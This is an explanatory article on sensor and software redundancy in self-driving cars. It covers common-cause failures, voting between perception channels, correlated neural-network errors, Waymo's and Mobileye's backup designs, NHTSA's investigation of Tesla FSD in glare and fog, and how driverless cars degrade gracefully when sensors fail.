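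A car can also run separate perception programs, so that one may recognize an object that another misses. Mobileye detects vehicles in two ways, by recognizing patterns in a single image and by triangulating from several cameras. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes redundant AI programs whose outputs go to a voter, plus a simpler program without AI as a fallback. Extra programs can't detect an object that no sensor recorded.

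### Two channels and a shared cause

A channel is one or more sensors and the software that interprets their data. Suppose two channels each have a 0.0001 probability of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or once in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability of a joint failure rises to about 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.000005 per hour. The car loses both channels once in 200,000 hours, about 500 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If β is the share of failures with a common cause and p is each channel's failure probability, then approximately

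P(both fail) = βp + p²

The first term dominates unless β is about as small as p. Cutting each channel's failure probability tenfold therefore cuts joint failures only about tenfold, rather than a hundredfold. A third channel helps little if the common cause disables it too.

The calculation also assumes that the car detects a failed backup right away. If a backup can fail silently and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will not be working about 5 percent of the time. The main channel then fails without a working backup about 0.000005 times per hour, which is as high as the rate of common-cause failures in the example.

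### Weather, wiring, data and updates

Weather is a shared cause of error even if two sensors err independently within any one kind of weather. Suppose it is foggy 1 percent of the time, and a camera and a lidar each miss 10 percent of pedestrians in fog and 0.1 percent otherwise. Overall, each misses about 0.2 percent. If the misses were independent overall, both sensors would miss 0.0004 percent of pedestrians. They actually both miss 0.01 percent, about 25 times as many, because the misses cluster in the fog.

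In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed the safety of its first Level 3 system. They warn that rain shortens detection distances and makes roads slippery, so a car often detects obstacles late when it also needs longer to stop. They also recommend modeling any factor that affects several channels, even if its effect on each one is weak.

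Some shared causes of sensor failure are inside the car. A blown fuse can cut power to several sensors, and an error in a shared clock can shift all their measurements. A minor collision can knock a radar and a camera out of alignment together.

Training data can cause channels that share no hardware to fail together. If neither the images nor the point clouds used in training included a person carrying a mattress, the camera network and the lidar network may both miss such a person. If the same people labeled both datasets, they may have made the same mistakes in each.

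A faulty software update can disable every channel that shares the updated code in every car in the fleet on the same day. Developers can limit the damage by installing an update on a few cars first.

The part that combines the channels can also fail. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) analyzes redundant sensors separately from redundant computers. In one of its designs, three microcontrollers send their results to a fourth, which takes the majority result. If each chip has a 0.0001 probability of failing in any hour, the probability that at least two of the first three fail in the same hour is only 0.00000003, which makes the fourth chip by far the weakest point.

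### Voting on whether to brake

The simplest way to combine channels is to have each one output a brake or no-brake signal, then apply a rule to those signals. In the table, each channel misses 1 percent of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of clear scenes, and false alarms are independent between channels. The third column assumes that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects every channel.

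| Brake if an obstacle is reported by | Misses per million obstacles, all independent | Misses per million obstacles, 5% shared | False alarms per million clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 590 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 19,400 | 1 |
| Any of three | 1 | 500 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three | 300 | 770 | 3 |

Braking whenever any channel reports an obstacle misses the fewest obstacles, but each added channel adds false alarms. Requiring both channels of a two-channel system to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the misses. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single channel.

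A third channel helps much less when the channels share misses. Under the "any" rule, it reduces misses only from 590 to 500 per million and adds 1,000 false alarms. If one of three voting channels fails, the car has to fall back on one of the two-channel rules. Braking when either channel detects an obstacle is safer at low speed, where a false alarm does less harm.

Werling and colleagues describe a two-out-of-three system with separate camera, lidar and radar channels. Each channel tracks objects, checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed, and requests emergency braking if it isn't. The car brakes hard if two channels request it. In normal driving, a "comfort channel" controls the car, and the vote matters only if that channel doesn't respond strongly enough. BMW's actual system, which drives in highway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour (37 mph), is slightly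 more complicated.

Voting can greatly reduce the amount of test data a developer needs. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them, respectively. A standard statistical correction adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, giving miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 0.000011. Showing this by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

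The example depends heavily on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose a common cause makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The system would then fail ten times as often as calculated, but 1,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of including no such case.

Developers get less credit for redundancy under ISO 26262 than this arithmetic suggests. They may build individual channels to a lower safety standard only if each channel can meet the original requirement alone. Because no perception channel detects every obstacle, Werling and colleagues conclude that developers must build each one to the full standard.

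### When the channels describe different scenes

Voting works only if the channels' outputs can be compared directly. A lidar may detect a truck and its trailer as one object while a camera detects two. BMW's design avoids this problem because its channels vote on braking rather than on lists of objects. Steering is harder to vote on because three channels may place the lane in three different positions, which leaves no majority. Averaging can also fail, since the average of "straight ahead" and "take the exit" leads into the barrier between them.

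Mobileye proposes a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system predicts where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses a prediction from the fallback system.

The result can be wrong in only three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its prediction.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its prediction, and the fallback is also wrong.
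- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its prediction and the fallback is wrong.

A wrong result requires two systems to fail. If each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong result is at most 3ε², the same as for a majority vote. In their 2024 presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz suggest one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of ε. The combined system would then fail at most about three times in a million hours.

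The method still needs a good guardian and a fallback that can drive the car. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of several safety architectures, notes that a design that switches to a fallback after a failed safety check can be sensitive to false alarms. Linking the checker's perception to the main system's reduces this sensitivity, but it creates a risk that developers will no longer build the two separately.

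### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

The Mobileye paper that introduced the RSS driving rules described earlier also argues that redundancy makes perception systems practical to test. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. They assume that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, so they aim for at most one dangerous perception error per billion hours. To test for this directly, a developer would have to record 3.3 million cars for a year.

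They propose three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The errors don't have to be fully independent. For any two subsystems, the paper assumes that

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

where c is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to occur together. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p or less, and reports a false danger with probability p or less, the vote gives a wrong answer with a probability of at most 6cp². (There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error.) With c = 1, the target requires p to be about 0.000013 per hour, or one error in 77,000 hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

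The argument still holds with some dependence. With c = 100, each subsystem would need to be ten times as reliable, which is still far easier to test than one error per billion hours. But c stays constant only if shared errors become rarer as fast as p². If 5 percent of each subsystem's errors also occur in another, c is 0.05/p, so it grows as the subsystems improve. The limit becomes 0.3p, and each subsystem may err only once in about 300 million hours, which removes most of the saving in test data.

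Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect different sensors to fail nearly independently. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to report false ones. They add that false detections in fog would make the car drive slowly, so a false emergency stop would do little harm.

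The reasoning is persuasive for radar but incomplete for lidar, because fog also weakens echoes from real objects, as in the earlier UltraPuck example. A camera and a lidar could therefore both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing in fog.

Mobileye later built its driving system around two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Each subsystem builds a complete model of the scene, and the company has built development cars that drive with only one subsystem. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* distinguishes this design from complementary sensors, which each supply part of a single model.

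Mobileye says each of its two subsystems needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data. It estimates that a system that merges sensor data early would need hundreds of millions of hours, although its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* gives that figure as "millions". In its description of the method, Mobileye multiplies the two subsystems' miss probabilities, which is correct only if their misses are independent.

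Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue for training the subsystems separately. In their mathematical example, two sensors are easy to learn from and a third, representing the camera, is hard. A single network trained on all three quickly learns to rely on the easy sensors and then takes a very long time to benefit from the hard one. BEVFusion's over-reliance on lidar is a similar problem. The example assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so it provides no evidence that this is true of real sensors.

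### How often channels make the same mistakes

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether neural networks make independent errors. They trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten letters or to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail on the same images.

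| Training data | Correlation for letters | Correlation for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate for each network | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Different network designs or starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training data helped, but the networks still shared most of their errors. On the letters, each of these networks was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 1 percent of the images, but a correlation of 0.58 implies that both were wrong on about 6.5 percent.

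The correlation was lowest, at about 0.25, on the images where the networks' confidence was lowest. It was close to 1 where their confidence was highest, possibly because some images were mislabeled. A system that relies on low confidence to detect errors would miss these shared errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. Showing networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far too correlated to give the full savings in test data.

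These are simple image tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Cao and colleagues' road data, described earlier, are more relevant. Misses by their camera and lidar detectors have a correlation of about 0.4. For objects within 10 meters, the correlation is only about 0.15, so much of the overall correlation probably arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

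For rare errors, the correlation plays the same role as β in the formula for joint failures, so even a correlation of 0.15 would make joint failures about three times as likely as the 5 percent in the example does. However, Cao and colleagues measured very common misses, many involving distant or partly hidden objects. The rare misses that cause crashes could be more or less correlated.

Measuring that correlation directly is impractical. If two channels each fail in one case in 10,000, their joint failure rate is close to one in 100 million only if the correlation is also around 0.0001. With N test cases, the random error in a measured correlation is about 1/√N, so confirming such a low value takes at least 100 million cases. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that testing the whole system directly would need about as much data.

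Developers therefore have to support claims of independence partly with physical arguments and with tests that expose all the channels to the same fog, power loss or software fault. Imperfect redundancy is still valuable. If 5 percent of failures are shared, two channels fail together about one-twentieth as often as a single channel fails. This 20-fold improvement is far smaller than the 10,000-fold improvement that independence would give.

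Mobileye has since set a less demanding statistical target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and to eliminate "unreasonable risk". A large fleet can test the first requirement directly. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, or roughly 7 million hours at 30 mph. This is enough to compare them with humans at a rate of one fatal accident per million hours, but far too little to test for a rate of one per billion.

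### Backups on Waymo and Mobileye vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operations with its sixth-generation system. The system has 13 cameras, down from 29 in the previous generation, and four lidars, down from five. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* puts the total reduction in sensors at 42 percent. Waymo says fewer cameras can cover the area around the car because each now has 17 megapixels.

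With fewer cameras, a single failure can leave a larger gap in camera coverage. Waymo relies on other types of sensors to fill such gaps. Its short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, and lidar and radar take over when a camera's view is limited. Neither can detect the color of a traffic light, so Waymo still needs another camera with a suitable view or a working cleaning system. Microphones provide another way to detect sirens, sometimes before the emergency vehicle is in view.

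Waymo also lists backups for the rest of the vehicle:

| Main system | Backup |
|---|---|
| Computer | A second computer, always running, that can bring the car to a safe stop |
| Collision avoidance | Independent systems that monitor the road ahead and behind and can slow or stop the car |
| Steering | A second motor, with independent controllers and separate power supplies |
| Brakes | A full second braking system |
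| Power | Independent sources for each critical driving system |
| Inertial sensors, which measure the car's motion | A second set; the two check each other, and either can take over |

Waymo does not limit its list of backup components to one generation of its system. Automotive Dive reports that the sixth generation has backup steering and brakes. Separate power supplies remove an obvious common cause of failure. With only two sets of inertial sensors, a disagreement alone does not show which set is faulty. The list omits failure rates and how much software the two computers share, so outsiders cannot calculate how often both would fail.

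Mobileye's robotaxi design puts more of its redundancy in perception than Waymo's does. In 2022, Mobileye showed a car driving through Jerusalem at night with both its camera subsystem and its lidar-radar subsystem, and said it planned to use this configuration in commercial robotaxis. Waymo merges data from all its sensors in one main system and adds independent collision avoidance.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argues that a car with separate subsystems can keep driving safely if one fails, while a car that merges its sensor data early must stop immediately. BEVFusion collapsed without lidar, which supports his concern about early merging, but Grace-BEV avoided that collapse by adding a separately trained camera branch. Mobileye's backup is also incomplete, because if the camera subsystem fails, the lidar and radar can still detect the car ahead but not whether the light has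 turned red.

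## Camera-only driving and the Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects the road and everything on it with cameras alone, so it has no lidar or radar to fall back on when the cameras can't see. Tesla and its critics have argued for years about whether cameras are enough. The most detailed public evidence comes from a federal investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust.

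### Tesla's case and the replies to it

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that a computer with good cameras should be able to drive because people drive by sight, on roads whose signs, signals and lane lines suit human eyes. Unlike a person's eyes, the computer's cameras cover every direction at once, and "a computer can never get sleepy", according to a Tesla post listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

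Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but they can do things that a fixed camera can't. In low sun, a driver can lower the visor, squint or lean over until the mirror covers the sun. People also crash in glare and fog, so matching them in those conditions is a low standard. Tesla can reply that most driving takes place in good visibility, where a system that monitors the road continuously could prevent many crashes.

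Musk also argues that a second type of sensor can make a car less safe, because the software must decide which to trust when the sensors disagree. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* quotes one of his messages to the site's editor, Fred Lambert: "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise."

Some evidence supports this. Traditional car radar can mistake a bridge for a stopped car. In Tao and colleagues' simulations, adding a working lidar to a faulty camera did not help when the software gave both sensors equal weight. But the car drove much better when the software weighted each region by its estimated reliability, so the problem was how the software combined the sensors.

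Removing the radar ends the disagreement between radar and camera but doesn't correct the camera's error. If glare hides a truck from the camera, a radar echo gives the software a reason to slow down. Without radar, the software may have no sign of the truck.

In the same messages, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Lambert replied with examples of high-definition radars, and Electrek says they are now common. If so, Musk's concession is a reason to add one, unless it costs too much or helps too little.

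Cost is a stronger reason to leave extra sensors out of cars that Tesla sells to the public than out of robotaxis. A buyer pays for the sensors up front and may drive the car for only an hour a day. If a robotaxi drives 200,000 miles, a $1,000 set of sensors adds half a cent per mile.

Cheap cameras also let Tesla collect training data from every car it sells. Another post in NHTSA's list says that Tesla's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 200 million miles a day, roughly the total distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by February 2026, though people drive most of Tesla's miles and the company can't use all the video. Tesla concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare.

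So much data should help the network recognize unusual objects, such as a person carrying a mattress, but it can't restore a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image. The data could also teach the network to drive carefully in poor visibility, because the recordings include people slowing down in fog, but the network would have to detect the poor visibility from the same images.

### Photon counting

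According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes. On that call, Musk described a network that uses the camera sensor's raw output and bypasses the processing that normally turns it into a picture.

Raw data can preserve detail that a processed picture loses. Suppose each pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, haze from a low sun fills the pixels to 9,000, and a pedestrian is 2 percent darker, at 8,820. The random photon error is about 95 electrons per pixel, so a difference of 180 in one pixel is weak evidence of a pedestrian. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the error to about 9.5 electrons, which makes the difference obvious. But if the processing turns every pixel above 8,000 electrons pure white, the pedestrian disappears from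 the picture.

If the haze saturates the pixels, no software can distinguish the pedestrian from the background. Fog and dust instead weaken the light from an object before it reaches the lens. Raw data would help detect the little contrast that remains, but thick fog may leave almost none.

Photon counting could therefore considerably reduce the harm from glare, but Tesla has published no tests to support the much stronger claim that it "eliminates" the problem. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much the method reduces glare, which hardware and software versions use it, and whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes under investigation.

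### Software that detects poor visibility

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also developed software that NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, and sent it to both new and existing cars. The system is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor for FSD and warn the driver in time.

Little is public about how the system works. In its July 2026 request, NHTSA names two versions or components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train each one, which threshold each uses, and how often each is wrong. Both are therefore probably neural networks that classify images, like some of the blockage monitors described earlier. They detect poor visibility from the cameras' own images, so they may fail to distinguish a washed-out view of a truck from a bright,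 empty road.

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on June 27, 2024, under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA (2025) later opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla said a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

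### The two phases of the investigation

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The figures for the first phase come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), and those for the second come from its 2026 notice of the same title.

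| | PE24031 | EA26002 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 17, 2024 | March 18, 2026 |
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more under review |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The number of vehicles rose because NHTSA added the 2025 and 2026 models, but the change in the alleged problem matters more. NHTSA first asked whether FSD could cope with poor visibility, which no camera can always do. It now focuses on whether FSD recognizes when it can't cope and leaves the driver enough time to respond.

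In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the degradation or warned the driver too late. NHTSA says that in each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

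An alert just before impact is almost useless. At 30 meters per second (67 mph), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 meters to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the alert at least four seconds before the car would reach it. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 meters per second, about 2.3 seconds is enough, but only if the driver is ready to brake.

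The driver is also a poor backup for a camera in these conditions because eyes and cameras both rely on visible light, so fog that hides a truck from the camera may hide it from the driver too. A driver who knows the system is working poorly can at least slow down, but NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known, or may not have realized that they were responsible for intervening.

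In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. Softening an alert can be reasonable, because drivers learn to ignore one that sounds too often and may then miss a real warning. But a driver watching the road can easily miss a silent yellow message, and one looking at a phone is even more likely to miss it. NHTSA has asked what evidence Tesla had for the change and whether drivers can dismiss the alerts.

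According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA says the data raise concerns about both the original and updated systems. In March, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

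NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis, whereas Tesla's unexpected braking drew more than a thousand complaints to the agency. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they have nothing to report when the system fails to detect that its visibility is poor and nothing is in the way.

### "Radar Saves Us"

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the first phase. NHTSA writes that the document appears "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The agency wants the emails, meeting notes, test records and data behind it.

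Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar detects dangers cameras miss. Electrek also cites reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk against removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras. The inference is plausible but rests mostly on the document's title. The document could describe a few old incidents, or contain an argument that other Tesla engineers answered. NHTSA's interest is better evidence than the title, because the agency already has the document.

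Answers to some of NHTSA's other questions could settle more of the dispute. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognize an obscurant after it comes into view. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused FSD to miss more real hazards.

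In the request, NHTSA cites 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, replying to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk says that it "can operate in all conditions". Asked whether a driver could text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Statements like these directly affect safety because FSD's only backup is a driver who expects to have to take over.

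Tesla had until August 12 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. The August 12 deadline still applied to the questions about detection distances, the softened alert and the error rates of the two failsafe programs.

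Tesla's answers do not appear to be public and may stay confidential. In August 2025, Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier reply, so there was no public version to release, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Redaction also limits what outsiders can learn from individual crash reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises this problem with three further deaths. A report that FSD was engaged is not evidence about visibility without a description of the light and weather.

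Tesla began giving version 15 of FSD to early-access users in November 2026 and claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla does not give the baseline. Even if the overall drop is real, performance in fog could be unchanged, because so few miles are driven in fog.

Version 15 also generates a moving picture of the street around the car for the driver's screen. If that picture stays clear when the camera images are poor, it could give the driver false confidence. NHTSA has asked Tesla to recreate what the screen would have displayed before each crash under investigation.

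### What nine crashes can establish

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is one for every 356,000, but this ratio is almost useless for judging the risk. Many of those vehicles may rarely use FSD, and the risk depends on how many miles they drove with it in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but even a complete answer would not separate out the miles driven in poor visibility.

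The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. On the other hand, NHTSA was looking for failures, and nobody has published a count of the times FSD drove into glare and slowed down properly or warned the driver early enough.

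There is also no matched fleet with radar. A fair test would need the same cars, software, roads and weather, with the radar switched on in half of the cars. Older Teslas with radar are a poor substitute because their software was different too. Suppose that in a fair test both halves drove the same distance, and the camera-only cars had nine crashes while the cars with radar had four. If radar made no difference, a split at least that favorable to radar would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time.

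Radar is the obvious remedy when FSD loses a vehicle ahead in glare or dust, because neither has much effect on radio waves and vehicles return a strong echo. The case for radar is strongest if the vehicle ahead was moving, since older radar software often ignored stationary objects, but NHTSA's notices don't specify whether it was. Pedestrians return a much weaker echo, so it is less clear that the radar Tesla removed would have saved the pedestrian who died in 2023.

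NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's degradation detection system works, and repeated cases of missing or late warnings are directly relevant. The agency doesn't have to decide whether radar would make Tesla's cars safer overall. If it finds a defect, Tesla could fix it without adding sensors, but it would have to make FSD recognize poor visibility sooner, which would cause more false alarms and make FSD hand control back to the driver more often.

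### The Cybercab has no driver to warn

That remedy requires someone who can take control. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and opens an audit of how Tesla certified them under the federal safety standards.

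If a Cybercab's cameras can't see well enough, for example because of glare, the software has to slow the car, stop it or refuse the trip. The passenger has no brake pedal, and a remote worker relies on the same cameras.

One advantage of removing the driver is that software can start braking sooner than a person. With a half-second delay instead of 1.5 seconds, a car traveling at 30 meters per second needs three seconds' notice of a stationary vehicle instead of four. But the faster reaction helps only if the software recognizes the problem. If attentive drivers rescue the car in nine out of ten cases when the system misses its own degradation, removing the driver means that ten times as many of these cases end in failure.

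Tesla can reduce the risk by limiting where and when Cybercabs drive, including keeping them at low speeds and off the road in fog. Glare is harder to avoid because the sun is low twice a day. The sun's position is predictable, so a planner could choose streets that don't face it, but dust clouds can appear without warning.

It is unclear whether Tesla does any of this. NHTSA's audit mainly concerns equipment, such as the foot control for the brakes that one federal standard requires. But NHTSA also asks for the Cybercab's automation level and any limits on its operation, including environmental conditions, in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026). Tesla replied after an extension to October 30. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the reply is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

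In May 2025, before Tesla's first robotaxis carried passengers, NHTSA cited its visibility investigation in a letter to the company and asked about plans for driverless Model Y cars in Austin. The agency asked how the cars would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, and whether they would respond differently if conditions changed during a ride, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla's Austin 'Robotaxi' plan raises questions from U.S. safety agency*. Tesla called all of its answers confidential, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

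The same question may soon apply to far more cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars the following year. Those cars have a steering wheel and pedals, but a warning would reach someone Tesla had told they could stop watching the road.

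## What the vehicle does when it can no longer see well enough

A driverless car that loses part of its view can drive more slowly, change its route, call for help or stop. Driving on with reduced abilities is called a degraded mode. The safest choice depends on what the car can still detect and on the traffic around it. Stopping keeps the car from running into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it.

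### From slowing down to stopping

The table lists the usual responses, from mildest to most drastic. Each company sets its own triggers, and a car can combine several responses.

| Response | Typical trigger | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Fog, or the loss of a long-range sensor | Drivers behind noticing the lower speed |
| Leave a longer gap | Slower or less certain detection | Other cars not filling the gap |
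| Avoid some maneuvers | A blind area to the side or rear | Another route |
| Ask remote staff | A scene the car can detect but not interpret | A data connection, a free worker and a safe place to wait |
| Pull over | A fault that rules out finishing the trip | Enough working sensors to reach a clear shoulder |
| Stop in the lane | Too little sensing to drive even a short distance | Other drivers seeing the car in time |

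The vehicle should calculate its speed from the stopping-distance equation, using the shorter detection range. It also has to leave a larger gap to the car ahead if its remaining sensors take longer to confirm that the car is braking. At 30 meters per second, an extra 0.4 seconds of delay requires another 12 meters.

Some maneuvers need a longer view than others. If a left turn across traffic takes five seconds and oncoming cars travel at 15 meters per second, the car needs to see at least 75 meters up the road. If it can see only 50 meters, it can instead make three right turns around the block.

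Remote staff usually advise the car rather than drive it. For example, a worker might confirm that an intersection is clear, and the car's software then drives it through. The car often stops in a traffic lane while it waits for the answer.

The last two responses both end in a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk can still be high.

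### A lidar failure at highway speed

Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph) at night when its long-range front lidar fails. A heartbeat check detects the failure after 0.3 seconds, by which time the car has traveled 9 meters. The front cameras and radar, the side and rear sensors, and the backup brakes and computer still work.

Suppose a car can recognize a dark, stationary vehicle 200 meters away with its lidar, but only 60 meters away with its cameras and radar. If the lidar fails, the highest safe speed is 20 meters per second (45 mph), assuming moderate braking after a half-second delay.

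Slowing to that speed at 2 m/s² takes five seconds and 125 meters, during which the car is going too fast for what it can see. If a stopped vehicle came into view 60 meters ahead just as the car began to slow, the car would hit it at 19 meters per second (42 mph) even with hard braking. Slowing at 5 m/s² would take only two seconds, but a driver following closely might not react in time. The planner can use the rear sensors to detect whether a vehicle is following closely.

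Next, the car has to decide where to stop. If the shoulder is wide and empty, it can move over and stop within about ten seconds. A car two meters wide on a 1.5-meter shoulder would stick out half a meter into the lane. The car also has to check the shoulder for parked vehicles and debris, with the same reduced view ahead.

Suppose a sensor fails while the car is on a bridge with no shoulder, and the next exit is 2 kilometers away. At 72 km/h, the car can reach the exit in 100 seconds. If the remaining sensors have one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, the chance of one during that time is about one in 360,000.

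If the car instead stopped in its lane for 20 minutes and a vehicle approached in that lane every ten seconds, 120 drivers would have to avoid it. If one driver in 10,000 failed to do so, the chance of a crash would be about 1.2 percent. On these assumptions, driving on to the exit is thousands of times safer.

The result changes if the lidar failed for a reason that also threatens the other sensors. If ice has covered the lidar and is building up on the cameras, the chance of losing the cameras before the exit might be 10 percent. The car should then stop while it can still see where to stop. The planner therefore needs data on why a sensor failed, as well as which one.

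### Handing over to a driver

A Level 2 car with the same fault can alert its driver and rely on them to respond, but the driver needs time to react. An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), gives typical reaction times from earlier research as 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a hazard the driver expects and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. With hard braking from 30 meters per second, a car stops in 165 meters if the driver takes three seconds to react, compared with 90 meters if a computer reacts in half a second.

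Those figures are for people who are already driving. Drivers taking over from automation can need much longer, because they may first have to look up, find the wheel and work out what is happening. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 57 meters in 1.9 seconds and about 770 meters in 25.7 seconds.

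The longest response times show that a system designed around the average driver would give some drivers far too little time. They don't predict how long drivers would take in an emergency, because people respond faster when they can see danger.

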